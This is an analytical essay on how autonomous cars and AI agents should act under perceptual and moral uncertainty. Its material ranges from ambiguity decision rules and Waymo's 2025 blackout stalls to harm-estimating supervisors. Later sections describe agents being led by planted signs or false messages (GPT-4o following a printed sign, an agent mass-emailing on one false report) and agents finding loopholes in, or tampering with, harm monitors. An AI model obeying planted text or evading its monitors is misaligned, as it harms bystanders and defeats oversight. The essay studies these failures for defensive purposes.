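In the earlier braking example, the car should brake hard when the chance of a pedestrian is above one in eighty. Suppose its designers are 70% confident that harm to a pedestrian counts the same as harm to a passenger, and 30% confident that it counts three times as much, because the pedestrian did not choose the risk. The average weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so the car should brake when:

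1.6 × 0.8 × p > 0.01, which means p > 1/128

Confidence in a moral theory works here as a probability would, but the calculation needs a common scale. If one theory absolutely forbids endangering a pedestrian, the designers have no obvious number to use in place of the 3. If they choose a huge number, the car's decisions can depend almost entirely on a theory they barely believe. For example, a weight of 10,000 held with 1% confidence raises the average weight to about 101.

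Perceptual and moral uncertainty are hard to check in the same way, even on a common scale. Engineers can test whether a car's confidence in what it perceives is well calibrated, but there is no similar test for 70% confidence in a moral theory.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that the situation should affect how much confidence an agent places in each moral theory. They imagine a small firefighting robot that can deal with only one of two fires in a hospital, in a country under blockade. One burning room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains scarce insulin that could save dozens of people if the blockade lasts. Utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, favours saving the insulin, while a rule to help anyone in immediate danger favours saving the patient.

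At first, the robot has 0.6 confidence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the rule. It lacks the time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably, so one of Szabo and Modgil's methods changes these figures to 0.2 and 0.8 when the robot evaluates saving the insulin. They stay the same for saving the patient, whose result is easy to predict. Utilitarianism gives the insulin 1 point and the patient 0, while the rule gives them 0 and 3:

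- saving the insulin: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
- saving the patient: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The robot saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment, because the insulin would have scored 0.6, still well below 1.2.

The adjustment does change the choice in another example, which replaces the rule with a mixed theory that applies rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in others. Both theories now score the insulin higher, utilitarianism by 1 to 0 and the mixed theory by 4 to 3. After the adjustment, the insulin scores 2.2 and the patient about 2.61, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories rank that option lower. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not consider it a defect.

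The calculation makes this hard to accept. Both theories rely on the same doubtful prediction about the insulin, so both lose the same proportion of their weight. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, so the doubt does not lower the insulin's score. The patient's score rises because utilitarianism, which gave that option 0 points, now counts for less.

The standard approach would express the doubt as a probability that the blockade lasts. If the insulin would save 24 people during a lasting blockade and nobody otherwise, a utilitarian should save the insulin whenever that probability is above 1/24, or about 4%. This shows how much doubt it would take to change the decision, and it leaves the values unchanged.

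Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to use their adjustment methods. They make the more persuasive practical point that an agent unable to predict consequences reliably may do better to follow a simple rule. They also cite psychological research suggesting that utilitarian calculation becomes less appropriate as uncertainty increases. But Keeling's distinction between what makes an action right and how an agent should decide can explain this without any change in moral confidence. A utilitarian can tell a robot to follow a rule because the rule will produce better results than the robot's poor predictions.

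Allowing the situation to change an agent's confidence in moral theories would also weaken the separation between its principles and its beliefs about the world. Someone who falsified or degraded the agent's data could then alter both, and an investigator would find it harder to tell which had caused a bad decision.

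## What caution costs when perception cannot be trusted

Designers have hardly any basis for estimating how often someone will falsify a car's sensor data. Economists call uncertainty about probabilities *ambiguity*, and an agent that faces it needs some rule for choosing. A common rule is to stop when unsure. This rule still requires a value judgement, because stopping can also hurt people and someone has to decide how much uncertainty justifies it.

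### Known and unknown odds

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the standard example. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can win a prize by betting on its colour.

When an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely, since yellow wins under either bet. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

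These choices break the principle in orthodox decision theory that a result shared by both options should not affect the choice between them. Whether it is rational to break this principle is disputed.

### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car detects a faint signal from the road ahead. If its sensor data are genuine, there is a 0.2% chance of a pedestrian. If somebody has falsified the data to hide people, the chance is 2%. Hitting a pedestrian has a harm of 1,000, and stopping in the lane has a harm of 10, from delays and the risk of a rear-end collision. The expected harm of driving on is therefore 2 if the data are genuine and 20 if they are falsified. The designers' best guess is a 30% chance that the data are falsified.

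The simplest rule is to take a weighted average of the probabilities. The chance of a pedestrian is then 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.74%, so driving on has an expected harm of 7.4, and the car drives on.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule uses a set of probabilities instead. It finds each action's worst expected result over the set and picks the action for which that result is least bad. The worst expected harm is 20 for driving on and 10 for stopping, so the car stops. The rule is less extreme than the worst-harm term in Geisslinger's planner, which ignores probability and would score driving on at 1,000.

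Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule between these two. It keeps the designers' 70% and 30%, but passes each expected harm through a function φ before averaging:

score = 0.7 × φ(expected harm if genuine) + 0.3 × φ(expected harm if false)

The car picks the option with the lower score. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choice as using a single probability. If φ curves upward, as squaring does, the bad possibility gets extra weight.

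| Rule | Driving on | Stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best probability | 7.4 | 10 | Drive on |
| Worst expected result | 20 | 10 | Stop |
| Average of squared expected harms | 122.8 | 100 | Stop |

The advantage of the third rule is that we can change belief and caution one at a time. If we make the car less cautious by having φ raise the expected harm to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, driving on scores 28.8 and stopping 31.6, so the car drives on with the same beliefs as before. If φ remains the square but a sensor check lowers the car's estimate of the chance of false data from 30% to 10%, driving on scores 43.6 and stopping 100, so the car again drives on, with its caution unchanged.

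The worst-result rule cannot make this distinction. It stops the car whenever the 2% figure is in the set, whether the chance of false data is 30% or one in a million. In an earlier working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set mixes beliefs with attitudes. If engineers delete the 2% figure, an investigator can't tell whether they had new evidence or had become bolder. If the set contains only beliefs, the rule allows just one attitude, which is to care only about the worst case.

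Another option is to permit any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can permit practically everything. Here it permits both driving on and stopping, so it doesn't help the car choose between them.

### Whether the two really come apart

Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, denies that the third rule separates ambiguity from the attitude towards it. In his example, a person bets on an urn whose contents depend on a draw from a second urn, and then learns a little more about the second urn. Intuitively, the extra information should make some bets more attractive. But in Epstein's version of the model, changing the person's beliefs can't produce that result while φ stays fixed. The modeller has to change φ, as if the information had altered the person's taste for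 caution.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's list of possibilities was too short to express the new information. Once the list includes the possible contents of the second urn, the beliefs change but φ doesn't, and the model evaluates the bets as Epstein thinks it should.

The reply seems right about the urns, but it makes the separation depend on which possibilities the designers have listed. They can treat news as a change in belief only if the list covers it. If the list omits a power cut across a whole district, news of one cannot change what the car believes about a dark traffic light, and engineers who want the car to behave differently will have to adjust its caution.

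The third rule also requires a number that designers may not have, such as the 30% chance of false data. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule needs only the list of possibilities, which is an advantage when any figure would be a guess.

Still, how likely the data are to be false is a question of fact, even when the evidence is poor. Choosing between a square and a straight line for φ is a value judgment that no test of the sensors could settle, because it determines how much guaranteed inconvenience some people should accept to protect others from a danger that may not exist. The people entitled to set a car's other value trade-offs should therefore set its caution as well.

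### Stopping when the lights go out

In the example, the harm of stopping was always 10. Suppose it is 5 on an ordinary evening and 40 when an ambulance is trying to get past, and the car cannot determine which applies. The worst expected harm is now 40 for stopping and 20 for driving on, so under the most cautious of the three rules the car drives on. Under that rule, the car stopped in the original example only because the designers had treated the harm of stopping as known.

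On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in a short time that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

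Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, so not all of the stops involved dark signals. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

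*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how these stops affected the city. The agency identified 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Seven reports concerned blocked public transport, including one vehicle delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

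These records do not show that a cautious confirmation check caused every obstruction. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, though it thinks its staff under-reported the problem because they had more urgent work.

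The wider pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services also has mixed causes. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. Some of these are failures to notice an emergency, and NHTSA did not state how many involved a car that had stopped because it was unsure. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, and told companies to focus their resources on fixing it. It named no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions local reports from Dallas, where a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment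 building.

### Who pays for the stop

Stopping burdens the car's passengers, but much of the burden falls on people who never chose to ride, including drivers behind, bus passengers, and patients waiting for an ambulance. Emergency crews also lose time. The head of NHTSA told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by Claims Journal, that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency to move cars. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders are in effect subsidising the industry. San Francisco County's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo and city officials agreed at a later hearing that the companies rely too much on first responders.

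A self-driving car company benefits when its cars wait, because the harm from waiting is much harder to trace than the harm from a collision. If a car enters a junction wrongly and hits someone, everybody can see who is responsible, but if it waits, the harm may be an ambulance delayed several streets away. A company that counts only collisions will therefore make its cars stop too readily, even if it is sincerely trying to be safe.

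The disruption also grows faster than the number of cars. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they become unsure about the same thing at the same time. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his flat, and Smith points out that some were blocking one another. Ethical limits on risk to others have a similar weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that two actions can each stay below a limit on the chance of wronging someone but together exceed it. A designer who considers only one car when approving a stop may be approving several hundred simultaneous stops.

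Waymo's fixes change both how its cars interpret dark signals and how cautious they are. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there good evidence that a dark signal has only lost power. This fix needs only accurate information about power cuts. Waymo also said it was refining its early confirmation rules to suit the present size of its fleet, which changes how much assurance a car needs before it moves. That change is a value judgement, even if it is a good one, because it moves some risk from people stuck behind the car to people in the junction.

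### Doubt as a means of control

If an agent must stop when it is unsure, anyone who can make it unsure has some control over it. Under the worst-result rule, an attacker needs only to add a bad possibility, such as a pedestrian ahead, to the set the car considers, because the rule ignores how unlikely that possibility is. The rule of Klibanoff and colleagues is harder to exploit because it gives far-fetched possibilities little weight, but in the example above, raising the chance of false data from 10% to 30% was enough to stop the car.

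Making a car's response to uncertainty less harmful is a better remedy than ignoring uncertainty, which would remove this influence but bring back the danger that caution was meant to prevent. A person who creates false uncertainty achieves less if the car slows down, or pulls over where there is room, than if it stops in a live lane. Pulling over has its own dangers, as the Cruise collision showed, so no single fallback manoeuvre is safe everywhere.

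### Handing the decision to a person

Another common answer is to let a human decide, as Waymo does with its confirmation checks. Whether this helps depends first on how much time there is. A car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres while a remote helper takes ten seconds to look and reply. The helper can therefore assist a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but usually can't prevent an imminent collision, and a stopped car is in other people's way while it waits.

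Waiting times can also rise abruptly. In an invented example, staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 70 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. Human help is therefore slowest when the most cars need it. It may also be unavailable if cars lose their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, not to lost connections.

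The person must also have better evidence than the agent. A remote helper depends on what the car transmits. If only the laser data is false and the helper has the camera images, the helper can see that the road is empty and correct the car. If the helper has only the car's processed picture of the scene, the helper will see the phantom too. With a misleading sign, both see the same false evidence, but a person may recognise it as a prank where a model would obey it. The two Claude agents in *Agents of Chaos* had the equivalent problem with text when they checked a report of stolen accounts by asking one of those accounts.

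Helpers also differ in skill. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies' standards and qualifications for them vary widely. The car may also reject their advice. Before Waymo had explained the delays, Smith suggested that the cars might have rejected everything their helpers recommended. The design choice is difficult because a car that can overrule its helper may stay stuck when the helper is right, but one that always obeys will also obey an impostor or a helper who has been misled.

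Someone standing beside the car can see far more. According to SFMTA, firefighters blocked by a driverless car first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release control to the firefighters. But dealing with the car takes them away from the fire.

Smith argues that standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably still depends on a person to take over, and companies should not classify it as a system that doesn't need one.

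### Guidance for agents that may be deceived

Language-model agents face the same choice between acting and holding back. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic points out that Claude often has limited context about the wider situation and may be the target of deception meant to provoke a harmful intervention. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on its own initiative.

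Ash's mass email, sent on the strength of one false message, is the kind of action this guidance is meant to prevent.

Holding back can also cause harm, as the San Francisco stops showed. Some alarming messages are true, and an agent that only raises concerns may fail to prevent a disaster it could have stopped.

Raising a concern is not inaction, since it brings in somebody who may know more. An agent's readiness to intervene drastically can also make its evidence less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intervention prevents a harm of 10 if a warning is true and causes a harm of 5 if it is false. Intervening is then worthwhile when more than a third of such warnings are true. If the agent receives ten true warnings and ten false ones, it should intervene. But once people learn that it does, some will send false warnings to use it against others. If the false warnings rise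 to thirty, only a quarter of the total are true, and the same policy does more harm than good.

This is a good argument for restraint, but it means the agent also doesn't intervene on the ten true warnings. The harm is small when a person can respond to the agent's concern in time, and large when nobody is listening. Declining also gives deceivers influence, since someone who can make an agent suspicious of a genuine request can stop it from helping.

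The reply does not apply well to a moving car. An agent can usually leave an email unsent without changing anything, but a car that simply stops becomes an obstacle. Jill's cautious choice of drug A was right because the drug's effects were known and fairly good, which would not have been a reason to leave her patient untreated. A car has an equivalent of drug A only if its designers have provided a safe place to stop and a way to get there without relying on the perception that may be wrong.

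## Methods that carry uncertainty into decisions, and how well they work

A self-driving car will block roads if it stops whenever its perception might be wrong, but it will eventually hit someone if it ignores that possibility. Its planner needs a measure of how reliable the current world model is, and a way to use that measure to decide when caution is worth the disruption.

### Informing the planner about gaps in perception

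Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested a simple approach in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* In a driving simulator, an agent learned by trial and error to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible, behind two vehicles that kept braking. It could accelerate or brake but not steer.

The researchers trained three agents. One always had a correct overhead view of the road. An "uninformed" agent had a view from which the researchers kept removing other vehicles, and an "informed" agent had the same faulty view plus a signal showing whether the missing vehicles were ahead, behind or both. The middle three columns show results with changing faults in the view.

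| Agent | Runs finished | Share of actions that were braking | Average gap to vehicle ahead | Runs finished with a correct view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct views | 0% | 22% | 23 m | 85% |
| Uninformed | 58% | 70% | 38 m | 70% |
| Informed | 33% | 57% | 29 m | 60% |

The uninformed agent kept further back even when nothing was missing. The informed agent adjusted its distance to the situation. In one run, it closed to 10 to 15 metres when the signal showed that only the vehicle behind was missing, and slowly dropped back when vehicles ahead were missing.

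Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the signal helps the agent adapt and generally complete its task faster while accounting for risks. The completion rates make this hard to accept as a safety benefit. The informed agent finished far fewer runs than the uninformed one, and its runs were about a third shorter, which suggests that many of its extra failures were collisions. (The published rates do not separate collisions from running out of time.)

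The rewards may explain this. An agent lost 50 points for either colliding or running out of time, and it earned points for speed. Better information about risk does not make an agent safer if its rewards encourage it to trade safety for speed. Luck in training could also explain some of the difference, since the researchers compared only one selected agent of each type. The signal was also always correct, which would not be true of any real perception system.

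Yan and colleagues instead built the expected errors into the design of a cruise controller, which keeps a car five metres behind the vehicle ahead. They treated missed detections as random switching between two states, "detected" and "missed", and added random noise to the measurements. The controller has a formula for each state:

- detected: acceleration = −2.61 × gap error − 1.76 × speed difference
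- missed: acceleration = −2.52 × speed difference

The gap error is how many metres too close the car is to the vehicle ahead, and the speed difference is how much faster the car is going than that vehicle. When the detection fails, the controller stops correcting the gap and only matches speed. Yan and colleagues prove that the average squared error stays within a calculable limit if their assumptions hold.

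Simulations compared this new controller with three common alternatives, using 500 runs per method. When the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed and the switching rates implied a missed detection about 11% of the time, all four controllers were stable. When the vehicle ahead varied its speed and detections were missing about 43% of the time, only the new controller remained stable, and the others' failures included collisions.

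The design requires engineers to know the error rates in advance, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these can change with weather, traffic and light. The controller also has to identify when a detection is missing, and it still receives an estimate of the other vehicle's speed. A spoofer can choose how often errors occur, and a phantom vehicle would put the controller in its "detected" state.

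### Predictions that leave the costs open

Grabowsky and colleagues' agent learned from one set of rewards, so anyone who wanted collisions to count for more would have to retrain it. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes a way to avoid this retraining. Engineers normally choose a penalty for each kind of mistake and then train a model to minimise the total. An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that they can train before anyone has chosen the penalties. Once the penalties are set, the planner treats the prediction as the true probability and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

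In the earlier braking example, the car brakes hard when the chance of a pedestrian is above 1/80. If a legislature decided that harm to pedestrians should count double, the threshold would fall to 1/160, and nobody would have to retrain the detector. This is close to Jeffrey's advice that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each judge how bad each mistake would be.

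If a detector output the true probabilities, this method would give the best action for any costs. No real detector does, so the omnipredictor's guarantee is weaker. For every cost function in a broad family, its average cost is almost as low as that of the best rule in some comparison class, even though the best rule can differ between cost functions. The guarantee is worth little if every rule in the class is poor. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the original work showed that omnipredictors can be trained efficiently for all convex cost functions, those whose graphs never bend downwards.

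Engineers can also improve an existing detector by adjusting its scores. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that Pool Adjacent Violators, an algorithm from 1955, can find one adjustment that serves many decisions at once. The algorithm never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. Suppose 10% of signals with a score of 0.2 came from real pedestrians, 30% of those with 0.3, and 20% of those with 0.4. The last two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them and, if the two groups are the same size, assigns both 25%. For every cost function covered by the guarantee, the result does about as well as any other adjustment that keeps the scores in order. But the adjustment cannot separate a phantom from a real pedestrian with the same score.

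*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) defines its guarantee as an average over one data distribution. A spoofer supplies data from a different distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Newer versions make forecasts one after another without knowing future outcomes. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes their aim as making *regret* grow more slowly than the number of forecasts. Regret is the total extra loss compared with the best rule in the class. If regret after 10,000 forecasts were 100, the average extra loss would be 0.01 per forecast. This still gives little protection against spoofing. The best rule receives the same false data as the forecaster, so both can do badly while regret stays at zero. One disastrous error also hardly changes the average.

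### Sets of labels with a chosen error rate

*Conformal prediction* gives the planner a set of possible labels instead of one label or a probability. Engineers first choose an error rate, such as 10%. They then score how badly the detector did on each of a set of examples it did not see in training, for instance by subtracting its confidence in the correct label from 1. With 99 examples and a 10% error rate, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new object, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

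Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.2. An object that is 45% likely to be a pedestrian, 30% a cyclist and 25% unknown then gets all three labels, and the planner can choose a speed that is safe whichever label is correct.

The prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, even if the detector's confidence is badly calibrated. This guarantee requires the new object and the test examples to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions and that their order carries no information.

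Like an average miss rate, the 90% figure can hide a gap between groups. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a detector could meet the target while including the correct label for 95% of adults but only 45% of children.

Engineers also make a value judgement when they choose the error rate, and they make it before the planner has a particular decision to make. A prediction set with a 10% error rate may be adequate for choosing a lane but far too unreliable for deciding whether to brake for a child. An omnipredictor doesn't require engineers to make that judgement in advance.

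Spoofing breaks conformal prediction's assumption of exchangeability, because the attacker deliberately chooses an object that the detector will get wrong. The prediction set may then contain only "vehicle" when the road is empty. The planner would have no reason to be careful, because a small set normally indicates that the detector is sure.

### Planning with several moral theories

The methods described so far give the planner better information but leave the weighing of values to a cost function. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, based on a procedure of Hansson's, that also handles disagreement between moral theories. The program considers each possible outcome of an action and checks whether the choice would still be defensible in hindsight. An outcome counts against the action if a different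 action could have led to a better result by some moral principle and also had better prospects by that principle when the agent chose. The program picks the action with the lowest total probability of such outcomes.

In their example, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. The library's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it, so the recommendation raises the overall chance from 30% to 54%. But there is a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the library used their data. If a pass is worth 1 and being found out costs 5, the expected values are:

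- recommending: 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29
- not recommending: 0.30

The program does not recommend the book, but the margin is so small that a slight factual error would reverse the choice. If the chance of being found out were 4% instead of 5%, recommending would score 0.34.

Kolker and colleagues also tried combining the aim of helping the student pass with a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so the probability of an outcome that counts against recommending it is 100%. The only outcome that counts against not recommending it is the student failing, which has a probability of 70%, so the program again does not recommend the book.

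The program has separate inputs for probabilities, values and rules, so a person can change one and see whether the decision changes. But it takes the probabilities as given. Kolker and colleagues deliberately limit the arguments to moral disagreements, and all the arguments use the same information. If that information is false, none of the moral theories provides a check on it.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to sequences of choices in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. They tested it on a diabetic man who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's. The planner chose theft when both lives had equal priority, since his was in greater danger. When the neighbour's life had strict priority, it had him wait at home, because any risk to her was unacceptable. Strict priority makes the choice depend on whether the probability of harm is exactly zero,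 which an agent with imperfect sensors can hardly ever establish.

The planner took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop to solve versions of the problem with 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect computing time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Choosing a car's path in traffic is a much larger problem, and Geisslinger's planner has to solve it about ten times a second.

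A simpler option is to leave planning to ordinary software and have a supervisor check the result. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) describe one in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*. It scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 from the viewpoints of a policymaker, a cyclist and the car's driver, and asks for a new plan when a score falls below a set threshold. For example, the policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays in its lane. If the car is *d* metres over the centre line, the score is:

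R = e^(−0.2 × d)

The policymaker's score is about 0.82 when the car is one metre over the line and about 0.55 when it is three metres over. The thresholds make the values visible and easy to change, but the scores depend on measured positions. If a false position puts the car back in its lane, the score returns to 1 and the supervisor has nothing to correct.

### A limit on the probability of harm

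Another kind of supervisor estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability exceeds a limit. People define the harm and set the limit, and the estimator supplies only the probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study this design in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

The estimator considers several theories of how the world works, each with a probability based on the data so far. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has three theories:

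| Theory | Probability of theory | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The products add up to an average chance of harm of about 16%, so a limit of 20% would allow the action. A more cautious rule uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is theory C, whose estimate is 90%, so the supervisor blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that this rule never underestimates the true chance of harm if the true theory is on the list and there is enough independent data from an unchanging source. They also prove a weaker result for data whose source changes over time, using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

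The researchers tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine exploded if a payout was too high. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. Averaging over the theories prevented every explosion under strict limits but allowed many under looser ones. The most cautious rules kept explosions rare by blocking almost everything, so the player also won little. Some less cautious settings overestimated harm in many cases but usually underestimated it for levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion, where accuracy mattered most.

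Even a supervisor with the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion during a game would be:

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

A limit of 0.1% per pull would reduce this to about 2.5%. Anyone who sets a limit per action therefore needs to consider how many actions it will cover, especially for a fleet of cars that makes millions of similar choices.

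*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes this kind of supervisor for advanced AI agents. Because safety rules can be ambiguous, the supervisor would estimate the probability that an action breaks at least one plausible interpretation of a rule. It could also reject questions about situations it rates as practically impossible, since its estimates are unreliable there. This is reasonable when declining to answer is harmless, but in a moving car, a good answer is especially important when the situation is bizarre but real.

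*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that accounts for the harm from not acting. It compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a limit. This suits agents whose inaction can hurt people, but the ratio doesn't measure how much an action adds to the probability of harm. Raising that probability from 0.001% to 0.01% gives a logarithm of about 2.3, while raising it from 10% to 30% gives only about 1.35. A limit of 2 would block the first action and allow the second, which adds far more risk. People can prevent this by also limiting the total probability of harm.

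The paper's main result is a mathematical argument that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The argument requires that nobody has selected the training data to mislead the predictor. It also does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a self-driving car overlooking a pedestrian in an unfamiliar situation, even if the car's predictor has no tendency to deceive.

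### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All of these methods depend on some sign that the evidence may be unreliable, and a successful spoof may leave none. In the ATLAS tests, most lidar detectors reported a sizeable share of phantoms with high confidence. But one detector mostly assigned confidence below 0.4 to phantoms that moved with the car, so a planner could have treated those phantoms with suspicion.

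Uncertainty estimates can also be manipulated. Published research has shown that people can manipulate the outputs of neural networks, including the probabilities the networks assign. Bengio and colleagues list such manipulation as an open problem for the harm estimator they tested on the gambling machine. They ask how to make sure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

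They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well as long as the record is accurate, so no amount of accurate data can show which is right. A cautious supervisor can keep both theories on its list and treat tampering as harmful in itself, which could help prevent the first act of tampering. Once tampering has occurred, the false record would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

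Independent sensors give a car evidence that an attacker may not control, but designers still have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar make independent errors, each missing 1% of pedestrians and reporting a pedestrian in 1% of empty places.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Phantoms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| React if either sensor reports a person | 0.01% | 1.99% |
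| React only if both do | 1.99% | 0.01% |

If a car with two sensors brakes when either one reports a pedestrian, an attacker who can fool only the lidar can make it brake for a phantom. If it brakes only when both report one, the same attacker can hide a real pedestrian. Choosing between these rules therefore means weighing the safety of people ahead of the car against the safety of those inside or behind it. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, an attacker would have to fool two sensors to create a phantom or hide a pedestrian.

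Adding a second sensor helped little in at least one case. Zhang and colleagues found that the ATLAS detector that combined lidar with a camera missed 68% to 100% of the vehicles hidden from the lidar, although the attack left the camera images unchanged. The comparable detectors without a camera missed 71% to 100%. Cameras might still help in other designs, since this was only one design and its developers had not built it to resist spoofing.

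Consistency checks compare new evidence with what the agent already expects. Zhang and colleagues gave one detector a memory that tracked which parts of the scene should be occupied and compared this with each new scan. At best, the memory reduced the share of hidden vehicles the detector missed from 86.8% to 82.3%. In the worst case, it raised the share of phantoms the detector accepted from 24.4% to 30.2%. It also improved accuracy on ordinary data, from 49.0 to 54.3 on the standard measure, so a developer might add it for that reason and overlook the increase in accepted phantoms.

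Checks between similar models can fail too, because the models may share a weakness, as they did in the stop-sign experiment.

*Provenance checks* establish where a piece of evidence came from. Bengio and colleagues want training data to distinguish "someone claimed x" from x, and to record most ordinary text as a claim, with its author and date. An agent that worked this way would record an email reporting an emergency as "a message claims that there is an emergency", and would still have to judge how likely the claim was to be true. The paper sets out requirements for this step but no finished algorithm, so it does not measure how many deceptions the step would catch.

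The agent Ash refused an impostor only where it could see that his identity did not match, which is a small piece of evidence that provenance helps. Knowing the source does not establish that the content is true, however. A digital signature can prove that an image came from a car's own camera, but the image may still show a misleading sign that somebody put beside the road.

An agent that obeys planted text is vulnerable even if it estimates the facts perfectly. In the CHAI experiments, GPT-4o followed a printed sign even though it had noticed the obstacle, so more accurate perception would not have changed the order it gave. A planner that only compares expected harms is safer in this respect because it has no way to take commands from a sign, although a sign can still mislead it about the facts.

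A separate harm estimator could protect a language-model agent in a similar way. It would estimate the chance that the proposed order to drive forward would lead to hitting the obstacle, and block the order if that chance was too high. The estimator has to treat the sign as evidence that somebody posted an instruction, not as an instruction to follow. If it is itself a language model that follows written instructions, the sign that misled the agent may mislead it too.
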